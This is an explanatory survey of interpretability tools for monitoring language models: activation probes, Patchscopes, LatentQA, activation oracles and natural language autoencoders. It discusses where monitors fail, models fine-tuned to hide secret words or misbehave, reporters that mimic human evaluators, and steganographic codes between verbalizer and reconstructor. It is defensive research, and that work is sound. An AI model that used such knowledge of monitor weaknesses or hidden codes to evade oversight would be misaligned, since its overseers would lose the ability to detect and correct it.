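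More training data and a probe with memory also help. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 weights on over a million labelled chunks of conversation, each a single request, action or explanation. The probe updates a small internal state at every token, so its score depends on earlier tokens. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, it detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model reading the text, detected 72.7%. The two were nearly equal on whole conversations (94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3), so the probe's advantage is mainly in locating the harm. With a threshold meant to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations, the probe detected 65.0% of harmful chunks.

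The probe also flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks in harmful conversations. Some of these may not be errors, because another language model supplied the labels, and many of the flagged chunks looked harmful when the researchers read them. The probe raised false alarms in 0.56% of unfamiliar harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.03% for Kimi K3. At the stricter threshold, the probe detected 72.7% of harmful conversations in real traffic and 92.1% of synthetic ones. With 64 simultaneous users, it slowed the target's output by 4.8% when the two shared a processor and by 0.6% when the probe had its own.

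A probe can have a high AUROC and still fail as an alarm. If 8% of harmless cases score higher than every harmful case and the rest score lower than every harmful case, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that allows 5% false alarms catches no harmful cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a real example. A probe read the activations of an AI agent that had just received a document with hidden instructions, and predicted whether the agent would follow them. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold set in advance to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. Gao considers the test too small to be conclusive. False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten steps have a 40% chance of at least one.

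The evidence is weaker for probes that look for the model's own misbehaviour. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception probes pick up irrelevant patterns and flag honest replies. A single general probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three methods of detecting harmful actions before a model takes them, using three model families, and all three methods gave negative results. Activations can show that the model is in a situation that invites a harmful action without showing whether it will take that action.

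### What people still have to supply

A probe can't detect a problem it wasn't trained to detect. If the medical model defers to a patient's wrong guess, a probe for cyberattacks will correctly return a low score, which won't reveal the deference. Adding probes can cover more known problems, but each new problem needs its own definition and labelled examples. Alfano and colleagues' probe covers one policy for one model.

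SAE features can reveal something that nobody listed in advance. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compare a model before and after a fine-tuning that made it misbehave, and select the features whose activity differed most. Someone still has to work out what those features represent and how they fit together. Even a correctly labelled list, like the one for the patient with chest tightness, doesn't explain the diagnosis. Attribution graphs add estimates of how features influence one another, but they also need interpretation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of features with a passage of text.

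## Reporters trained to answer questions about activations

A probe is trained for a single question, and each new question requires new labelled examples. If a language model could take activations as input along with text, a researcher would only have to type a different question. Anthropic hopes that such reporters can act as probes "on demand".

To build a reporter, researchers run the target model on some text and save activations from one of its middle layers. They insert these into a second language model, at positions where it would normally hold information about tokens, and add a question in ordinary language. Then they train the second model, usually a copy of the target, to give answers the researchers already know. If the target was reading an angry film review, the right answer to "Is this a positive sentiment?" is no.

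### Patchscopes and SelfIE

The first reporters of this kind were not trained for the task. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) takes an activation from one run of a model and puts it into a second run on a different prompt. Suppose the activation comes from the word "CEO". The second prompt contains several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and ends with a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with the saved one and let the model continue. If the saved activation encodes the word, the model should write "CEO". The same procedure can test for a country's capital, using the prompt "The capital of X is" with the country's activation in place of X.

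Patchscopes can follow a computation from layer to layer. At the last token of "Alexander the Great", its descriptions changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. Without any training data, it clearly outperformed probes on six of twelve tasks about facts and common sense, and did about as well on five.

The second run contains nothing from the original prompt except the activation, so the answer cannot draw on the rest of that prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the answer can still include facts the activation didn't hold, because the later layers continue computing. For example, a model can write "Paris" from an activation that encodes only "France".

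Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, put the activation where a message would normally stand and ask the model to summarise the message. They tested this on stories from a text game, where the model had to keep track of the state of objects. The summaries recovered 60% to 80% of that information, about as much as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Chen and colleagues also score each word of a summary by how much the activation raised its probability:

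relevance = P(word | earlier words, activation) − P(word | earlier words)

If the summary is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have supplied only "Mount Everest", and the model may have added the rest because such words usually follow that name. The later words would then score low. A low score doesn't prove the activation lacks the information, though, because the model might have guessed a word that the activation also encodes.

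Untrained reporters are often brittle because the early layers of a language model normally receive token embeddings (the starting list of numbers for each token), which look quite different from middle-layer activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents training the reporter as the way to fix this mismatch.

### LatentQA

In *LatentQA* (2026, first posted in 2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a reporter to answer open-ended questions. To get activations with known descriptions, they gave the target an instruction. Told to "Be a pirate", the target answers "What color is the sky?" with "It be blue, matey!" Another language model writes questions and answers about the instruction, such as "What is the model's goal?" and "To sail the Seven Seas." Nobody checks these answers against the activations, and the conference abstract calls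 the data "pseudo-labeled".

The researchers made 16,732 examples in this way. They took activations from layer 15 of a Llama model with 8 billion weights and put them in place of the token embeddings in a copy of the model. Training adjusted the copy to maximise

log P(answer | activations, question).

A reporter could simply repeat the words "Be a pirate", because the activations above those words contain them. Pan and colleagues therefore often left these activations out and gave the reporter only those from the question about the sky. The remaining activations can still reveal the pirate instruction, because each token's activation includes information from earlier tokens.

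In one test, a hidden instruction told the target to act as one of 25 scientists. The reporter received only the activations from the user's messages, and its answers identified the scientist 92% of the time. It beat GPT-4, which read the whole conversation, by 18.7 percentage points. One target, playing Claude Shannon, hinted that it was a codebreaker. Its words fitted Alan Turing equally well, but the reporter's answer pointed to Shannon. Accuracy depended heavily on model size, and a pair of models with 1 billion weights each was right only 12% of the time.

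In another test, the reporter had to give facts about a person or thing that the target had just read about, such as the sport an athlete plays. It averaged 70% over six kinds of fact, against 38% for linear probes and 32% for Patchscopes. This is weaker evidence about the target, because a reporter that recovers only the name from the activations can supply many of these facts from its own training.

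Pan and colleagues concede that their reporter may hallucinate, because they have no true descriptions of activations to check its answers against. They argue that a hallucinating reporter could not score so well. That rules out wild guessing, but not correct answers that come from the reporter's own knowledge. Their second argument is stronger. They were also able to use the reporter to steer the target towards a behaviour described in words, which would be hard if the reporter's answers had nothing to do with the activations.

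### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) kept this design in *Activation Oracles* and trained their oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In the largest group, 600,000 examples from web pages and chat conversations, the oracle receives one or more activations and has to write the text that came just before or after them. Another 336,000 are yes/no questions, such as whether a statement is true or a review is negative, from seven existing collections. The remaining 64,000 come from Pan and colleagues' data.

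Recovering nearby text needs no human labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like. But the task also directly trains the oracle in text inversion, where it recovers the input and answers from that instead of from anything the target added. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit this by supplying a single activation in two thirds of the yes/no questions, since a long run of activations makes the text easier to reconstruct.

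An oracle's prompt names the layer, then has one placeholder for each activation, then the question. Pan and colleagues had overwritten the reporter's own numbers at the placeholders. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this one layer further in, the activations grew 100,000-fold during training. They fixed the problem by adding a rescaled copy of the target's activation instead:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

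Here *h* is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, *v* is the target's activation, and ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. Suppose each activation has two numbers instead of thousands, with *h* = (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* = (0, 20). The direction of *v* is (0, 1), so *h*′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). A *v* of (0, 40) gives the same result, because the oracle receives the direction of the target's activation but not its size.

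#### Secret words and hidden misalignment

The main tests used models with planted secrets. In one, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B had each been fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The researchers asked the target for the word, and it gave an evasive answer. They then asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle named the word 21% of the time, even though the word was not in the text and the oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. The best earlier method that reads a model's internals, based on the logit lens, named it 4% of the time.

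In another test, the target followed an encoded instruction that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of reading internals. Anthropic notes that clever prompting of the target worked even better on this test.

The hidden-misalignment test used six models fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. For each, the researchers took the fine-tuned model's activations on a harmless request for a joke, subtracted the original model's, and asked the oracle to describe the difference. An AI auditor read ten of these descriptions and guessed what the fine-tuning had done. It scored 2 out of 5 on average, the same as with an earlier method that needs tuning for each task.

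A score of 2 means the auditor found the topic, such as finance, without noticing that anything was wrong with the advice. Higher scores may have been impossible, because five of the six models showed almost no misalignment outside their topic. The result is therefore evidence that an oracle can help find what a model was fine-tuned on, but it gives little evidence of whether an oracle would reveal that a model is misaligned.

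Scores also depend on which activations the oracle receives. An oracle trained only on Pan and colleagues' data named 4.4% of the secret words when it received activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when it received only the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Karvonen and colleagues could tell which input worked better because they knew the words, but an auditor looking for an unknown secret couldn't make that comparison.

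#### More varied training data

Karvonen and colleagues also trained oracles on parts of the mixture. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, oracles trained on all three kinds of data did best, and in the other two they were within the margin of error of the best. The larger amount of data alone could explain this, so they also compared mixtures on Qwen3-8B with the total fixed at 400,000 examples. A mixture with 60% text recovery did better on most tests than one with none, even though it had fewer examples of answering questions. The full mixture of one million examples did best overall.

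In one of these tests, the target had been fine-tuned on facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite foods and sports. The oracle saw activations from a sentence that gave only the person's name. For the open models, its accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture. It was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, where the extra kinds of data made no clear difference. The targets' own limitations may partly explain the low scores. The targets answered open questions about these people correctly more than 80% of the time but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no.

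But more variety doesn't always help. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding about 180,000 questions about sparse autoencoder features, but left them out because the results were mixed.

#### An oracle's own inferences

A more capable reporter's answers are also harder to interpret, because it can draw its own inferences from the activations. Anthropic gives the example of a target that has picked up several clues about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. The reporter might combine them itself and answer "Irish", which would misreport what the target represents even though it is correct about the user. A linear probe can do far less of this because it only computes a weighted sum of the activations.

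Unlike a sparse autoencoder, an oracle reveals only what someone thinks to ask about. It also doesn't explain how it reached its answers, and producing one answer takes more computation than producing the activation it describes.

### Building better oracles

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce two common faults: invented details and answers too vague to check. They blamed much of this on Pan and colleagues' training questions. They argued that activations often don't contain the answers to these questions, so training on the questions rewards guessing.

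Their replacement starts with reasoning that the target wrote. A language model splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that text. For example, it might ask which approach the target is about to try.

This was the most useful of their four changes. By itself, it raised the oracle's score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, on a scale that corrects for guessing. Reading five neighbouring layers instead of one added about 0.05, and practising text recovery on the target's own writing instead of web pages added 0.03. Doubling the strength of the inserted activations barely changed the total, but it raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%.

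With all four changes, the score reached 0.435, but Bauer and colleagues call the gain in capability marginal and the gain in ease of use substantial. The total includes, for example, a score for how specific the answers are, which rose from 0.076 to 0.205. They also trained oracles on particular tasks about a model's reasoning, and these consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. For a question defined in advance, a probe therefore remains the option that needs less compute.

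The test suite, AObench, has eleven tasks. One tests whether the oracle's answers differ in a meaningful way when it is given activations from identical words that followed different earlier text. An oracle that only recovers the words the activations came from would fail. Other tasks test whether the oracle can predict what answer the target would give if someone interrupted its reasoning, or whether the target is about to abandon its current approach.

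Building the suite showed how easily a test can mislead. On a task about detecting sycophancy, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. It nearly always answered "No", but it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, and its AUROC was 0.83. On another task, the oracle had to explain why the target was about to change its mind. It scored 1.26 out of 5 with a single activation and 2.10 with the last fifty, which was higher than the target's own score when it answered the same question from the full text. Bauer and colleagues warn that the language models that grade such open-ended answers are unreliable.

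### How much confidence an answer deserves

Oracles write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and Karvonen and colleagues had not trained theirs to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of attaching a confidence level to an answer. The researchers tested four oracles based on Qwen and Gemma models on the secret-word game, where every answer is clearly right or wrong. They used 20 words, 100 prompts and three ways of asking, which gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle.

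The simplest way to measure the oracle's confidence is to have it write a number from 0 to 100. A second is to request one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and use the probability the oracle gives to "very high". A third is to use the probability of its answer. A fourth is to ask the same question twenty times with some randomness and take the share of answers that match the most common one, so if 15 of 20 answers are "blue", the confidence is 0.75. The fifth, forced choice, compares the probabilities of the 20 possible words, so it requires a list of them.

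The table shows the range over the four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, so lower is better. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Method | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
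| Probability of the answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement over 20 samples | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence number an oracle writes is not a reliable sign that its answer is right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" nearly every time, and one of the Qwen oracles gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. In one pair of answers about a model hiding the word "blue", the oracle wrote 100% for both the right answer and the wrong one, while agreement over twenty samples gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Torrielli and colleagues suspect that chat training is the cause, since it tends to make models sound sure of themselves. The label probabilities are more useful because they reflect the oracle's uncertainty without relying on what it writes.

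Forced choice also improves the answers. When the oracles wrote freely, most of their errors were words such as "secret" or "password", often taken from the question. When forced to choose on those same samples, the oracles picked the right word in a third to a half of cases, so they had more information than their written answers conveyed.

However, an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidates, so agreement among answers is the most reliable choice. Agreement can also serve as a filter. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each secret word and kept only cases where at least 80% agreed. This discarded about four fifths of the cases, but 94.3% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 46.6% without the filter.

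### What labels can't teach

Agreement measures how stable an answer is. An oracle that had learned to give the answers people expect might give the same one twenty times out of twenty, whether or not it was true of the target. Torrielli and colleagues could detect errors only because someone had planted the secret words. Many questions about a model's internals have no known answer, so nobody can write labels for them.

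Christiano and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with their story of an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what the camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, while others lose it but tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears safe. To predict the video correctly after such tampering, the network has to represent the tampering in some form, so it contains the information people want.

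People train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious on the video. They hope that it will go on to answer truthfully in harder cases. Write *z* for what the network represents and *x* for what people can see, namely the video and the actions. The direct translator works from *z* and gives an answer *d*(*z*), while the human simulator works from *x* and gives *s*(*x*). In every training case,

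*d*(*z*) = *s*(*x*) = the label.

Training measures only the distance between answers and labels, so the two reporters have the same error.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | No | Yes | No |

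The argument is only that training could produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating what the network already represents is the most natural way to answer. But they argue that the labels don't guarantee a reporter that answers this way, and they want a method that works even in the worst case. Extra cameras and more careful people would make more cases easy to label, but a sufficiently capable AI might still find plans that fool them.

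The same problem affects activation oracles. Many of their yes/no examples ask whether a statement is true, and the labels are based on what people know. An oracle could learn to report whether the target represents the statement as true, or it could learn to recover the statement from the activations and assess it independently. Both strategies score the same when the target is right, but their answers differ when the target is wrong or encodes something that people don't know.

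The secret-word results give some grounds for optimism, because the oracles sometimes named a word that the text didn't contain, even though none of their training examples came from a model with a secret. But each model in these tests had learned one narrow behaviour, so success on these tests doesn't tell us how an oracle will answer when a model's knowledge goes beyond that of the people who train the oracle.

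Later work has looked for training methods that favour the direct translator. One idea in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A direct translator's answers are harder to predict because it sometimes answers "no" to a convincing video, whereas a human simulator always answers "yes". But a reporter could also earn this reward without translating the network's internal numbers. It could use them as a source of randomness to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible, and answer accordingly.

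Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They proved that no training that relies on feedback and depends only on how the AI behaves is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, an AI reads weather measurements and answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about rainfall but have no record of sunshine. Even perfect feedback on the rainfall answers is consistent with an AI that answers the sunshine question with whatever its evaluators would accept.

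Training may still often produce an honest reporter, and methods that also examine the reporter's internals could do better. Training an activation oracle on labelled answers isn't one of these methods, because the oracle is scored only on what it writes, even though it reads the target's internals.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality and telling it how good the oversight is each time. In use, the model would be told that its evaluator is ideal, though nobody could provide such an evaluator during training. The hope is that the model has learned how answers should change as oversight improves and can extend the pattern. Again, the training labels can't show whether it extends the pattern correctly.

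Bauer and colleagues are more hopeful about changing what the training checks. They expect natural language autoencoders to be a better starting point for oracles, because their training tests whether the activation can be reconstructed from its description, which doesn't require a person to know the answer.

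## Reporters trained to describe activations well enough to rebuild them

People can't label most activations, because nobody knows what they encode. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) uses two language models instead of labels. The verbalizer describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Nobody has to judge the description, because a computer can compare the rebuilt activation with the original number by number.

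Several people had this idea independently. In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design called a Consistency Lens. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented Anthropic's version during a fellowship there, with early advice from Roger. At about the same time, Chalnev built Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, which also pair a verbalizer with a reconstructor and train them in much the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit both designs and list scale and use in audits among their own contributions.

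### The round trip

The verbalizer is a full copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for four or five short snippets describing an activation vector and contains a placeholder for that vector. The researchers replace the placeholder's token embedding with the activation, rescaled to a fixed length much greater than an ordinary embedding's. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it. The verbalizer writes up to about 500 tokens.

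The reconstructor is also a copy of the target, but it stops at the layer the activation came from. If that was layer 20 of 32, the reconstructor has 20 layers. It processes the description inside a short prompt of its own, and a final step turns its activation at the last token, *h*′, into the reconstruction:

*ĥ* = *Ah*′ + *b*

Training sets the matrix *A* and the vector *b*. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain that the step that applies them is necessary because the reconstructor has just processed a description, while the target was processing the original text. Their activations therefore lie in different regions of the same space, and the step maps one region to the other.

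In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbalizer received the activation at the line break, before the model had written anything. Its description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit". The description also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which wasn't in the prompt.

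### Measuring the reconstruction

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so an NLA describes an activation's direction but not its size. The same is true of Karvonen and colleagues' oracle.

A value of *L* is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained:

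FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the mean of all the activations. A reconstructor that returns this mean for every description scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from each is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.3) for the first and (0.1, 0.6) for the second. Its squared errors are 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 and 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17, which average 0.15. The fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7.

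The FVE formula compares vectors, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the description are true. The formula also gives no extra weight to the information people care about. Suppose the last word of the input accounts for 30% of the variation in the medical model's activations, and the patient's guess for 1%. A description that includes the last word but omits the guess will score much higher than one that does the reverse.

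### Training the two models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first started from plain copies of the target, but the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token embedding. They now begin with a "warm start" on written examples. They cut off snippets of text at random points, save the target's activation at the last token, and have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise what a language model would need to keep track of at that point. One snippet, about the arrest of Korean officials in 1519, breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary covered the need to complete the dynasty's name, the formal chronicle style, and the coming account of a cabinet meeting. The verbalizer learns to produce such a summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. At this stage, the pair usually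 reaches an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

After that, training no longer requires summaries. At each step, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch, and both models learn from the results.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. Its input is the description, its target is the original activation, and each training step adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the squared distance between its output and the target.

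The verbalizer can't learn this way because its output is made of separate words, which can't change by small amounts, so we can't calculate from the error how to adjust each weight. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each finished description, and the basic score, or reward, is −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Suppose the verbalizer writes four descriptions of one activation, and their squared errors are 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is −0.3. Training makes the fourth description more probable, because its reward is 0.1 above the average, and makes the first less probable. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a smaller replication on Qwen3-8B, which ran for 500 steps and used eight descriptions for each of 256 activations per step.

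This reward takes no account of whether a person can read the description. To keep the text fluent, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtract a penalty for moving away from the warm start:

penalty = β × average of log(*P*(text now) / *P*(text after the warm start))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over texts that the verbalizer now writes, of the log of how many times more probable each text has become since the warm start. Bazzani and Mossing multiply it by β, which they set to 0.01. A description that has become ten times as probable contributes log 10, or about 2.3, which adds 0.023 to the penalty. A garbled string of 200 tokens, each a hundred times as probable as before, contributes 200 × 4.6 = 920, which adds 9.2. The verbalizer can therefore change what it writes quite freely, as long as the starting verbalizer might have written something similar.

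The reward in the final recipe uses the logarithm of the error. The researchers added the logarithm to limit the effect of a few extremely large activations in Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, but it was no longer needed for this once they scaled all activations to the same length. In informal tests without the logarithm, training was slower but the descriptions were better written at the same FVE.

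NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount. Others have reproduced the rise on open models. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, for example, ceselder reports an increase from 53% to about 78% over 800 steps.

### Evaluations with known answers

A description can produce a better reconstruction without being more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore built five evaluations from activations that should encode a known fact, and tested whether the fact could be recovered from the NLA's description. The facts included user traits, such as occupation, that the conversation implied. Another evaluation used transcripts of about 30 multiple-choice questions each, with a black square marking one option per question. The square always marked the correct option in some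 transcripts and a wrong one in others, and the test was whether the description showed which.

Scores improved during training on all five evaluations, but some gains were small. On classification, the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. The researchers suggest that the activations may lack the missing information, the test may be noisy, or the information may be hard to put into words. Since the score started high, the verbalizer had probably already learned most of what this test measures by imitating Claude's summaries. Of the NLAs for the three models, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE but the best scores on four of the five evaluations. The targets differ too much for a fair comparison, but this result is a reason not to rank NLAs for different models by FVE.

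Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five. The evaluations can therefore show progress during training but not whether anyone needs an NLA to get the answers. Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that the target could not reliably report from the text: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. They asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 wordings, and for almost every wording it answered more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, gave much better answers from the text alone, so a test of this kind works only with targets that can't already do the task.

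Bazzani and Mossing also found that more training can make an NLA less useful. Scores on all their evaluations rose sharply over the first 100 steps. After that, the NLA kept getting better at revealing secret words and at naming concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. But it got worse at revealing when a book was written and which method the target had used to solve a maths problem, even though the reconstructions were still improving. They suggest that a description has limited space, and that longer training fills it with whatever helps reconstruction most. The decline conflicts with the steady gains for the Claude models, perhaps because the tasks differ. Anyone using an NLA in an audit should choose when to stop training it with tests that resemble the audit.

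The choice of layer also matters. The Claude NLAs each read one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. Bazzani and Mossing trained theirs on layer 24, but it named six secret words more reliably when given activations from an earlier layer. They then trained a version that receives activations from 28 layers but still rebuilds only layer 24. It was better at revealing those six words and about as good or better on the other tests.

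### Hidden codes and copied text

The training objective does not require the description to be true or even meaningful, so an NLA could satisfy it without explaining the activation.

One way is a hidden code, also called steganography. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "big" whenever the first number in the activation was positive and "large" whenever it was negative. The reconstructor, which trains alongside the verbalizer, could learn to decode this, but a human reader would not notice it. Early experiments without the warm start showed that the risk is real, because some NLAs drifted into garbled text while their FVE went up.

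To look for codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions, passed the new versions to the reconstructor and measured how far the FVE fell.

| Change to the description | What the change disrupts | Fall in FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | A code in the choice of words | Small |
| Shuffle its bullet points | A code in their order | Small |
| Translate it into French | A code in the English wording | Small |
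| Make it coherent | Also removes contradictory claims | Substantial |
| Summarise it in two or three sentences | Also removes most of the detail | Substantial |

The small falls did not grow during training. The larger ones may have, but the last two changes remove information as well as wording, so they should cause a fall even without a code. Overall, the tests are good evidence that the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning of the text.

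Paraphrasing, shuffling or translating a description can't detect a code in its meaning. Suppose the verbalizer always said that a text mentions a king when the text was a dry historical chronicle with no king in it. The claim would survive all three rewrites, and the reconstructor could learn that "king" stands for chronicles. NLA descriptions do contain many false claims about the input, often on a related theme. Kantamneni, one of the NLA's developers, thinks it is reasonable to try adding rewrites like these to the training as a safeguard. That would discourage codes in the wording, but a verbalizer would still get the full reward for falsely mentioning a king.

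The other way to meet the objective is to copy the input. The reconstructor consists of the target's own early and middle layers, so if the description repeats the original text, those layers can largely recompute the activation. The description would then report the input accurately but tell the reader nothing new. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences but that quotation doesn't dominate. They also point out that complete copying is impossible, because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

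That limit offers less protection than it seems to, because a short quotation can be enough to rebuild much of an activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They also built an NLA that receives the activations from 12 neighbouring positions, which reached about 0.8. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for their standard NLA. The standard NLA evidently does more than copy, and the 12-position NLA's extra copying did not clearly worsen its results on their evaluations. Still, a high FVE by itself is weak evidence that a description contains anything beyond the last few words of the input.

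Šekrst and Geld object more generally that a description can earn the reward by identifying the activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first half is enough to locate the activation, researchers could delete the second half, or replace it with a false account that doesn't change the reconstruction, and the score would stay the same. Statements about the input, type (a) in the earlier table, could therefore earn most of the reward, while a statement about what caused the output adds to it only if it helps rebuild the vector.

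Training on reconstruction can penalize a description for omitting something that no person knows about, which training on labels can't. In Christiano and colleagues' story of the diamond, an NLA's reconstructor would have to rebuild the activation of a network that represents the tampering with the camera. If the tampering makes a large difference to that activation, a description that omits it will tend to score worse. This advantage depends on how much of the variance the tampering accounts for, and people may misunderstand the description that restores the missing part.

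### The influence of the warm start

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the warm-start summaries from the text, without access to the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompted it to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'", and they admit that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The summaries therefore have the same weakness as the human-written sentences that InterpNET learned from.

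Later training doesn't necessarily correct this. The penalty discourages every departure from the warm start, and the reconstructor has already learned from the summaries which activations go with which phrases. Suppose Claude had written "the patient wants reassurance" about every patient who offered a diagnosis. The reconstructor would learn to turn this phrase into the activation for an offered diagnosis, and the verbalizer would get a good reward for writing it, whether or not the medical model represents any wish for reassurance. Reinforcement learning would replace the phrase only if different wording of the same length improved the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

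Claude wrote its summaries in short paragraphs with bold headings, and the NLAs kept this style throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect the summaries to bias the content of the descriptions too, but did not study this carefully. They used mostly ordinary documents instead of chats so that Claude had less reason to speculate about what an AI assistant might be thinking. But the prompt asked about expected tokens and "epistemic" attitudes, so when a description says the target expects or doubts something, the wording may come as much from the prompt as from the activation.

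### NLAs as a starting point for oracles

Unlike an activation oracle, an NLA doesn't need a question. This is useful when an investigator has only a vague idea of what went wrong. It also removes one source of error. If an investigator asks an oracle whether the target represents the user as Russian, the oracle's answer can come from the question instead of the activations. But an NLA's description may not mention what the investigator wants to know.

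Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried starting an oracle from an NLA, as Bauer and colleagues suggest, using Opus 4.6 and question data from Pan and colleagues. They fine-tuned verbalizers from four points in the NLA's training, and all did better than an oracle that started from the plain model. But verbalizers with more reinforcement learning were not consistently better, and one with only the warm start sometimes beat them.

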